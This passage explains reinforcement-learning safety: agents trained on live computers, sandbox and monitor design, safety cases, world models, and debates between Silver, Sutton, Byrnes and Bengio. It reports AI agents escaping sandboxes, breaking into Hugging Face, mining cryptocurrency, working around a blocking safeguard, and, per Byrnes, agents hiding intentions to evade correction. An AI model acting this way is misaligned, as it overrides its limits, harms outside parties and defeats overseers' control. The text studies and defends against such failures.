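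*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) did test reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded language models for giving risky advice, and without any countermeasure nearly all the models' answers became misaligned, including answers to unrelated questions. To confine the bad behaviour to particular prompts, the researchers tried training models on various sets of documents before the reinforcement learning. One broad set kept misalignment outside those prompts close to zero with every seed. The bad behaviour spread with at least one seed for each of the other sets, and also for the simpler method of changing the prompts during training. The spread began at very different points in different runs, so a developer who trained a model once and stopped early could easily conclude that a countermeasure had worked when it had only delayed the problem.

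## Training language-model agents on real computer systems

Developers now train many language-model agents by letting them operate working computers, where a bad run can affect people and machines that have nothing to do with the training. The terms of the earlier theory carry over to this setting as follows:

| Term | The workshop | An agent on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| State | Working or Broken | Files, running programs and network connections |
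| Action | Careful or fast use | A command, or a call to a tool such as a browser |
| Transition probabilities | The chance p of a breakdown | How all the software responds to each command |
| Reward | 2, 1 or 0 | A score from tests or another grader |
| Reset | A new machine | A fresh copy of the sandbox |

A *sandbox* is an isolated software environment that is supposed to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The agent sees only the output of its commands, not the whole state. Nobody knows the transition probabilities, because they depend on how millions of lines of code respond to any command the agent might run.

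*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an open-source agent called ROME, describes a training system of this kind. The system repeats three stages. The agent works on a task in a sandbox, giving commands and reading the results, until the episode ends. A grader then gives the whole episode a single numerical reward. The training program then updates the agent's weights from the episodes and their rewards, and the updated agent starts on new tasks. The update is a version of REINFORCE that assigns credit to chunks of interaction with the environment rather than to single tokens. A programming task consists of a description, source files, tests and instructions for rebuilding the same software every time. The system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, and programmers control them with operations called "step" and "reset".

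Verma notes that earlier research used simulators that an experimenter could easily reset. A sandbox is also easy to reset, but resetting it restores only the sandbox. If the agent has sent a message, copied a file to another company's server or run up a bill, those effects remain when the next episode starts on a clean machine. The regret bound for optimistic Q-learning relied on resets to limit the loss from any mistake to one episode. When actions have effects outside the sandbox, the episodes become parts of one long process that may contain traps.

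Even rare leaks matter when there are enough episodes. If one episode in 100,000 affects something outside the training environment, a million episodes will produce about ten such cases, and the chance of none is about 0.005%.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the company told a model built for long tasks to work on a public benchmark and post the results only on an internal messaging service. The benchmark involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and its instructions are to publish results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead of OpenAI's, despite sandbox restrictions meant to prevent this. The leak was harmless, and OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-breaking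 entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

ROME's developers first learned of a problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some were attempts to reach resources on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital money. The training curves had not alerted anyone, and one would not expect a reward based on completing tasks to show this kind of behaviour.

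The team first treated the violations as an ordinary security incident, possibly caused by a break-in or by a staff member setting the limits on outgoing traffic incorrectly. But the violations recurred over several runs, at no regular time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs, the team could see that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

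In the most striking case, the agent set up an unauthorised remote-access connection to an outside address. It also mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training. No prompt had asked for these actions, and the tasks did not require them.

*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The matching timestamps and logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused its behavior. The account of the incident includes no test of that.

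The behaviour might have come from training before reinforcement learning. ROME had learned from about a million code repositories and from records of stronger models using computers. This could have left it with a tiny chance of starting a mining program in any given episode, so over a large number of episodes it would eventually start one.

Reinforcement learning might also have made the behaviour more common by accident. If an agent mines cryptocurrency and also passes its tests, basic REINFORCE gives credit to the mining as well. If mining doesn't affect success, this averages out over many episodes with a suitable baseline, but a rare action may not occur often enough for that.

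The stronger term "instrumental" suggests that the agent gained a means to some end. More computing power or an outside connection would help with many goals, as the theorems about power imply. But mining took computing power away from training, and the account doesn't show what the agent would have done with the money or the connection.

A useful test would be to run the same tasks on the versions of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning. If the behaviour occurred in one in 10,000 episodes before training and one in 1,000 after, running 30,000 episodes with each version would produce about 3 cases from the earlier version and 30 from the later one. The account includes no such counts, so outsiders would need the team's logs and saved models to check the explanation.

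The team responded by collecting its logs and classifying the problems it found. It then built tasks with hidden temptations, such as a code-editing job in which changing protected system files looks like a short cut, and produced examples of safe solutions for later training. The team doesn't report how much this reduced the behaviour. In the simulated office described earlier, a learned habit of asking before destructive actions carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools, so examples may not protect against an action nobody anticipated.

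### What happened in evaluation and what happened in training

ROME misbehaved during training, but OpenAI's most serious incident, in July 2026, happened while the company was evaluating its models' skill at cyberattacks, when their weights were not changing. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models lacked their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI expected them to stay in a sandbox. They escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

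METR's independent investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. They may have learned to look for the scorer during earlier training on flawed tests, but the incident cannot show that they did. A planner might have done the same if its objective was the score and its model included the outside network. The attack is therefore evidence of what a capable agent may do in search of a solution, but it doesn't establish that learning was the cause.

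In another case that OpenAI reported in July, a model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a safeguard blocked the attempt, the model worked around it and openly explained that it was doing so. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result. Shields can miss such sequences because they check one action at a time. Whether an agent should be allowed to upload a file may depend on where it got the contents an hour earlier, so the shield needs a state description that includes this history.

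OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When it then replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed actions, the model issued a command to end every program it had permission to end on the machine, but the command timed out.

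The incident of 20 September 2026 happened during training. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the model's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. After its search tool gave no useful results, the model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to be closed, and sent questions to a public chatbot.

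This did far less damage than the July attack, but it could have had a lasting effect on the model. Suppose the chatbot had supplied the right name and the grader had checked only the answer. If the other attempts in the group had failed, GRPO would have reinforced this one and made the model more likely to leave its environment the next time a search failed. Resetting the sandbox would not have undone that update to the weights. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

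OpenAI paused training twice that summer and autumn. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. After the September incident, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

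Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted cyber evaluations involving outside systems and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

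### Closing the environment again

For its most advanced models, OpenAI has replaced the live web during training with what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents still have browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, but they can communicate only with approved agents. The offline world already existed on 20 September, when the model found a way out of it, according to the company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

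The offline world is a simulator of the web, and developers can reset it because nobody else is using it. But an agent that has practised only where its actions have no consequences could learn habits that do harm after release, when a post may mislead a reader and an order may cost somebody money. The saved pages are also incomplete, and an agent that can't find the answer in them has more to gain from looking outside the simulator.

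Closing an environment also doesn't give its designers the full knowledge that planning requires. A planner's model lists every possible transition, but the designers of a sandbox know mainly the ones they intended. OpenAI had kept some outside connections for services such as logging and identity checks, and it then assigned agents to attack its own training systems, a practice called red-teaming. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services", each of which gave them some limited form of internet access.

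OpenAI ran these tests in isolated copies of its systems, where the agents' trial and error did little harm. The company fixed many of the flaws and said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it. That is encouraging, but it covers only the agents and methods that OpenAI tried. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company acknowledges more powerful models may find unknown weaknesses.

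A stricter solution would be to physically disconnect the data centres from the internet. OpenAI says complete isolation isn't currently feasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said that isolation would also require research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. OpenAI has said it will restore live access when better safeguards justify it, but according to Engadget it has not described those safeguards.

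### How quickly people can stop a run

Since no sandbox is certain to contain an agent, developers also need to be able to detect problems and stop the agent. In August, OpenAI described a system that examines a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

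OpenAI later replayed records of the July attack through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This suggests people would have had time to intervene. But OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, so the replay tests it on a case its designers already knew about.

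The September incident was a test on a new case. The monitor flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and somebody had to cancel it by hand about two and a half hours later. At one command every ten seconds, an agent can take 900 actions in that time.

In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room to make stopping research jobs more reliable. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job has an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks whether the job may continue before producing any output. After a decision to stop a job, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. The check does not depend on the code for each experiment, which researchers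 change often.

Stopping agents quickly limits the damage but can't undo it. A fast stop would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which came more than a day after the agents left their sandbox, but the first question to the chatbot would already have been sent.

Stopping an agent can also affect what it learns, as it did for the robot carried in from the rain. If the training program discards a stopped episode, the stop has no direct effect on the policy. If the program counts the episode as a failure, the agent might learn to stay in the sandbox, or to leave it without triggering the alarm.

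OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September, deal with part of this problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends keeping a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions. But it also recommends penalising attempts to exploit the training environment. A penalty can discourage only the attempts a grader detects, so undetected ones may still earn a reward.

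### A safety case before training starts

The same guidelines propose that developers write a *safety case* before they begin a frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to developing a system, which includes training it.

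Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers in charge of a run would be responsible for its safety case and for responding to any incident, and that their performance reviews would take this into account. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

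Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer could make in a safety case: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The first argument is hard to make for models like those that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during research, which weakens the last two. A safety case for training therefore has to depend mainly on controls.

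Such a document can record tests of those controls, including which models attacked the sandbox, how much computing power they used and what they found. It can include measurements of how long a stop takes, and reviewers can check whether the training tasks still contain known loopholes. It can also record who accepted the remaining risk and what evidence would make them stop the run.

Combining these results is harder because the failures may not be independent. Suppose the sandbox fails in one run in 1,000 and the monitor misses one escape in 100. If these failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 100,000. But an agent that can find its way out may also be good at hiding. If every agent that escapes can also evade the monitor, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 1,000. Red-teaming should therefore test whether agents can escape and stay hidden at the same time,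 as OpenAI says its own tests did.

A safety case written before training cannot establish what the finished agent will do, because that agent doesn't exist yet. Engineers can analyse an aircraft's design before it flies, and they can compute and read a planner's policy before anyone uses it. For a training run, reviewers have only the starting model, the tasks and the results of earlier runs. They may be able to forecast the agent's score, but not how the agent will achieve it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

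It helps to update the document during training. The guidelines recommend using models saved partway through a run to attack the sandbox, which gives some evidence about the current agent but not about the more capable one that further training may produce. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with limits beyond which the developer should not proceed, since good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a model that can recognise them.

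Before training ROME, its developers could have written in good faith that the sandbox limited the agent's network access. The firewall reports would have contradicted that claim. If their safety case had required them to stop the run when that happened, they could have looked for the cause while the agent was idle, whether that was an intruder or the agent itself.

Competition can also influence how a company's own managers use a veto. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, and that the first threshold would depend on whether developers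 can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

OpenAI suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

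## Planning with a learned model, and proposals to return to explicit models

Reviewers cannot check a trained agent's policy before training has produced it. With a model of the environment, they could compute a policy and check it before the agent acts. When nobody can supply a model, an agent can estimate one from experience and plan with that. Researchers often call this learned model a *world model*. The agent can use it to predict the results of actions without taking them, but errors in the model can lead to bad plans.

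### Learning from imagined experience

Dyna, a design from 1990, applies the same learning rule to real and imagined experience. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. Decide whether the next experience will be real or imagined.
2. Pick a state, which for a real experience is the current one.
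3. Choose an action.
4. Get the next state and reward, either by acting in the world or by asking the model.
5. If the experience was real, update the model.
6. Update the value estimates from the temporal-difference error, and start again.

In the version called Dyna-Q, step 6 is the Q-learning update.

In the workshop example, the agent used the machine fast three times and broke it on the third. Under Q-learning, the estimate for fast use rose from 1.95 to 1.975 on that step. A Dyna agent also records that one fast use in three led to Broken. If it replays this model until the estimates settle, fast use is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9 × 2/3) = 5. Before the breakdown, the same calculation would have given 20. A single accident therefore makes fast use look worse than careful use, provided the agent knows that careful use is worth 10. But the agent had to break a machine to learn this, and its estimate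 for fast use was highest just before the breakdown.

Sutton tested Dyna in a six-by-nine grid maze with a reward only at the goal. Halfway through the second trip, an agent without planning had learned only the last step of the route. An agent that added 100 imagined steps to every real one had already worked out a policy for much of the maze, and it generally found the best route by its fourth trip.

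He then changed the maze after the agents had learned it. When a barrier closed the short route, their models still showed it as open, so they kept trying it until their failures corrected the models. Dyna-Q found the longer route after about 800 steps. When a shortcut opened instead, Dyna-Q never found it, because nothing in its model led it to look there. A planner discovers that an option is worse than its model predicts by trying it, but may never try an option that its model wrongly rates as poor.

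Sutton remedied this by adding a bonus proportional to √n, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried an action in a given state. With the bonus, the agent found the shortcut. In the workshop, this bonus would be dangerous because it grows without limit. An agent that had always used the machine carefully would eventually try using it fast, however likely a breakdown seemed.

### MuZero and Dreamer

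Sutton's agents stored their models in tables, while MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, uses neural networks. One network turns what the agent sees into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. A second predicts the reward and the next internal state for each action, and a third estimates the value of an internal state and which actions are promising. MuZero uses all three to search ahead through possible sequences of actions. Training adjusts the networks until their predictions match what happened over the next few steps. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi about as well as AlphaZero, whose programmers had supplied the rules, and it also learned to play Atari games.

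MuZero is trained only to make its internal state useful for predicting rewards, values and moves, so the state need not resemble a board. A person who looked at one of MuZero's plans would see lists of numbers with no obvious meaning.

The Dreamer agents also learn to predict what they will see, then train a policy by reinforcement learning on imagined sequences. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. Every agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of play, during which the agent could die any number of times.

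The fourth version, Dreamer 4, learns without playing. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. Learning from a fixed set of recorded experience is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video from the players' actions, then to predict their actions and rewards, and finally practised inside its own predictions.

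Hafner and colleagues tested the finished agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7% (about seven episodes). Experienced people take about 20 minutes to find one. The result is still remarkable, because finding a diamond takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions and the agent had never acted in the real game before the test. Compared with only imitating the players, practice inside the learned model helped more on the harder steps than on the easier ones.

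To test Dreamer 4's world model, the researchers had a person try 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. In the earlier model, large structures appeared after the person had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Accidents that happen only in a model

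Hafner and colleagues give safety as a reason for training an agent inside a learned model, because a partly trained robot is often unsafe to run in the real world. Mistakes the agent makes inside the model do no physical harm, however often it repeats them. People can also watch Dreamer 4's imagined sequences as video, so they have something like a plan to inspect before the agent acts.

A model learned from records can predict an accident correctly only if the records contain similar accidents or the model generalises well from other data. Records of Minecraft play contain falls into lava because players fall in quite often, since it does them little harm. A workshop that has always used its machine carefully has no data about fast use, so an agent trained on its records would be equally justified in predicting that fast use would go well or badly.

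A person watching the imagined video can catch only the mistakes they would recognise. If the model leaves out a breakdown, the video shows a machine running smoothly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety. Errors can enter through the observations, the model's memory, its predictions, the evaluation of plans or their execution, and later updates can make these errors permanent.

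### How a planner finds its model's mistakes

A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a planner will do with it, because the planner picks the action with the highest predicted value rather than a random one. An action can have the highest predicted value because it is good or because the model's prediction is too high.

Suppose the workshop's machine has several fast settings, each of which gives a reward of 2 and breaks the machine with probability 0.2. The true value of each setting is 7.14, less than the 10 from careful use. The agent estimates each setting's breakdown rate from records of five uses in other workshops, which replaced their machines after every breakdown. Its estimates are correct on average.

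A setting that breaks the machine in 20% of uses, on average, has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of causing no breakdowns in five uses. If that happens, the agent estimates that the setting never breaks the machine and is worth 20.

| Fast settings on record | Chance that at least one looks perfectly safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.96% |

With 20 settings, the agent is almost certain to expect 20, get 7.14 and break the machine after five uses on average. Giving it more options or a more thorough search makes the result worse. The same bias arises when Q-learning takes the maximum of noisy estimates, and when an agent over-optimises a learned reward model.

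An agent that can act will discover such a mistake, as Sutton's agents did at the barrier, but in the workshop it does so by breaking the machine. An offline agent gets no correction during training and may be deployed with full confidence in its plan.

### Pessimism about what the data don't cover

The usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning is to judge each action by a cautious estimate instead of the most likely one. If a setting has survived five uses, a breakdown rate as high as 45% is consistent with the records at the 95% level. At that rate, the setting is worth only about 4, so the agent chooses careful use. The fast setting would need 26 uses without a breakdown before the cautious estimate favoured it. A setting with a true breakdown rate of 0.2 survives 26 uses about 0.3% of the time, so the chance of a mistake among 20 such settings is only about 6%.

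Researchers have built this into learning algorithms in several ways. MOPO, a method from 2020, subtracts a penalty from each imagined reward,

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u measures how uncertain the model is about that state and action, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues published the same year, treats every action that the data don't cover as leading to a state with a very low reward, where the imagined episode ends. This is R-max turned upside down, because an offline agent can't try unknown actions to find out what they do. A third method, conservative Q-learning, has no model and lowers the estimated values of actions that the recorded agents seldom took.

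Dreamer 4 relies on simpler precautions. A penalty keeps its policy close to the behaviour of the recorded players. Half of its training sequences show players completing a task, and Hafner and colleagues excluded that half when training the model's predictions, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". If the training data included a dangerous jump only in recordings of players who survived it, the model would learn to predict that everybody survives. The model also doesn't receive the agent's task as an input, so it can't predict success just because the agent was given that task.

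Pessimism can make an agent reject worthwhile options. A setting that breaks the machine only 2% of the time is actually worth 16.95, but after five uses the cautious agent rejects it along with the others. The penalty also depends on how well uncertainty is measured. MOPO estimates uncertainty with neural networks, which can underestimate it in unfamiliar situations, where the penalty matters most.

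### Guaranteed safe AI

A different response is to build a model that people can check, instead of relying on whatever model the agent has learned. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to.

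This extends the model checking that engineers can already do for a known MDP to AI systems in general. The system can be a neural network that learned by trial and error and that nobody understands, because the verifier checks only whether its outputs are safe. Unlike a reward function, the specification is something the system can satisfy completely. Once the chance of breaking a machine is below the limit, lowering it further gains nothing, so the specification doesn't push the system towards extremes.

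Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. With a better theory of structures, engineers brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The researchers argue that testing alone can't provide comparable assurance for AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

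They rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Causal models generated by machine learning and tested against human-made ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
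| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

On this scale, MuZero and Dreamer 4 would be at level 1. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may not be possible for systems that deal with people or the world economy. For people, they suggest that the model list a range of possible behaviours without predicting which will occur, and that the verifier check the system against all of them. A wide enough range would include what people actually do, but it could make almost any useful action impossible to certify.

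### Whether anyone can write an adequate model

The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model explicitly. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1%, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps, and it falls as n grows.

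Finding ε is difficult. Developers could measure how often a model is wrong on ordinary data, but an agent that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find the rare plans where the model is wrong, as the workshop's planner did with its 20 settings. The bound has to hold for the plans the agent will choose, and a capable agent may choose ones nobody has considered.

Their second reply is that an AI system could carry out complicated dangerous plans only if accurate models of the world were possible. This is a fair point about deliberate takeovers, but it doesn't cover accidents, since an agent can break a machine without having any model of breakdowns. A system could also have a model that is good enough for its plans but that people can't read or verify.

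The third and strongest reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and in a model they are at least written down. In the workshop, anyone can see that a proof depends on p being below some number, and can measure p. But the assumptions also have to be complete. The designers of the hide-and-seek game would not have listed the bug that let seekers ride on boxes, and OpenAI found unexpected routes to the internet through services it had connected itself. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

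The specification can be as hard to write as the model. It is easy to state that two robots must not collide, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice requires a definition of harm and a model of what each user will do with the advice.

The idea therefore looks most promising where people control most of the environment. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is developing systems to protect the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as energy networks, according to Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI*. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA launched a programme called CLARA in February 2026 to combine machine learning with automated reasoning (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify,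 and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic version of their world model as they learn. The aim is to allow formal analysis of the model and to detect, measure and correct deviations from what the designers specified.

Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports that Dalrymple himself now thinks a complete guarantee may not arrive in time. He sees technical work to control AI systems and limit the harm they do as the most realistic course for now.

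### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also want an explicit model of the world, but in a system that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that develops theories to explain its data and uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. They expect it to help with scientific research, to act as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems, and to help researchers build more capable systems safely.

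A predictor can acquire something like a goal by accident if its training rewards it for what its answers cause. Suppose people ask it whether a bank will fail. If it forecasts a 95% chance of failure, customers may withdraw their money, which would almost certainly make the bank fail. A predictor trained on how its published forecasts turn out would learn to make forecasts like this because they come true. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by training the predictor only on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world, or by asking it what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

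*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, turns this into a formal argument. Its central condition is *consequence invariance*, meaning that training gives the predictor no incentive to influence events through its predictions. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the system also learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals. Separate, auditable code carries out any searches or other actions and withholds answers that seem too risky.

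The main result is that, under the stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes it to do that. This is better than hoping that a system without goals stays that way. But somebody still has to show that a real neural network meets the conditions, and goal misgeneralisation shows that a network can learn something its training didn't require.

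The argument also applies only to the predictor, not to the people or programs that use it. A predictor used as a guardrail would face an agent that searches for actions the predictor will allow. If the predictor misses one harmful plan in 100, and its misses are independent, an agent that submits 300 different harmful plans has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The guardrail must therefore limit how often an agent can try again, or treat repeated refusals as a warning.

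Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from the Canadian and German governments to pay for more researchers, its own computing centre in Canada and an office in Berlin. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada is providing 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros. A theorem about safety can't show whether a predictor trained in this way can match the abilities of ordinary language models, but the money will let LawZero test this.

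### The case for more experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose nearly the opposite. They argue that AI systems are running out of useful human data and can't exceed human knowledge by imitating it. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs, which mathematicians had written over many years, and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. They expect future agents to learn continuously over months or years from rewards that measure real results. A health assistant's reward, for instance, might depend on its user's heart rate, sleep and steps.

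Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn world models and plan with them. They disagree with Dalrymple and Bengio about where the model comes from and who checks it. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the agent corrects its model by acting and seeing what happens, and no verifier checks the model before the agent acts on it.

They acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they also claim three benefits for safety:

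- An agent that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes. It could work around broken equipment, or notice that it is upsetting people and stop.
- People can correct a bad reward gradually. In Silver and Sutton's design, a neural network combines many measurements into a reward, and feedback from users adjusts the combination. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the reward would change before it had used up the Earth's resources.
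- Experiments in the physical world take time, which may limit how quickly AI can improve itself.

The first benefit is real for agents that would otherwise follow an outdated model. An agent with a fixed map would keep walking into Sutton's barrier. The second works for mistakes that people notice and can undo, and it is roughly how developers correct rewards today. The third is weaker than it looks, because world models exist to replace slow real experience with fast imagined experience. It also doesn't apply to software, where OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days.

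### Why critics expect correction to fail

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of this kind of agent, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but thinks the plan for controlling it would fail.

His first argument is about reward hacking. An agent rewarded for its user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Using the user's feedback to choose the reward doesn't help if every available combination of measurements becomes dangerous when an agent pursues it far enough. The agent could also obtain the feedback it wants by threatening or manipulating the user.

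Byrnes also distinguishes the reward function from the agent's learned values, which the agent uses to judge plans before carrying them out. A plan unlike anything in training can score differently on the two. For example, people who have never taken an addictive drug may avoid it because they expect to enjoy it too much, although the brain's reward system would register it as good. The next reward usually corrects an agent's mistaken values, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its reward function.

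His most important point is about the ordinary way of fixing agents, which is to run one, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. He expects this to work for some time, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to predict that its developers will correct it. The agent can then treat correction as another obstacle and hide what it intends to do. Silver and Sutton's second benefit depends on the agent letting people see the problem and fix it.

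Byrnes thinks that today's language models are a misleading guide to agents trained mainly on rewards, because language models take most of their behaviour from human text and those agents would not. In the later *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that people have to write the rewards for such agents in code, while they can instruct a language model in ordinary words.

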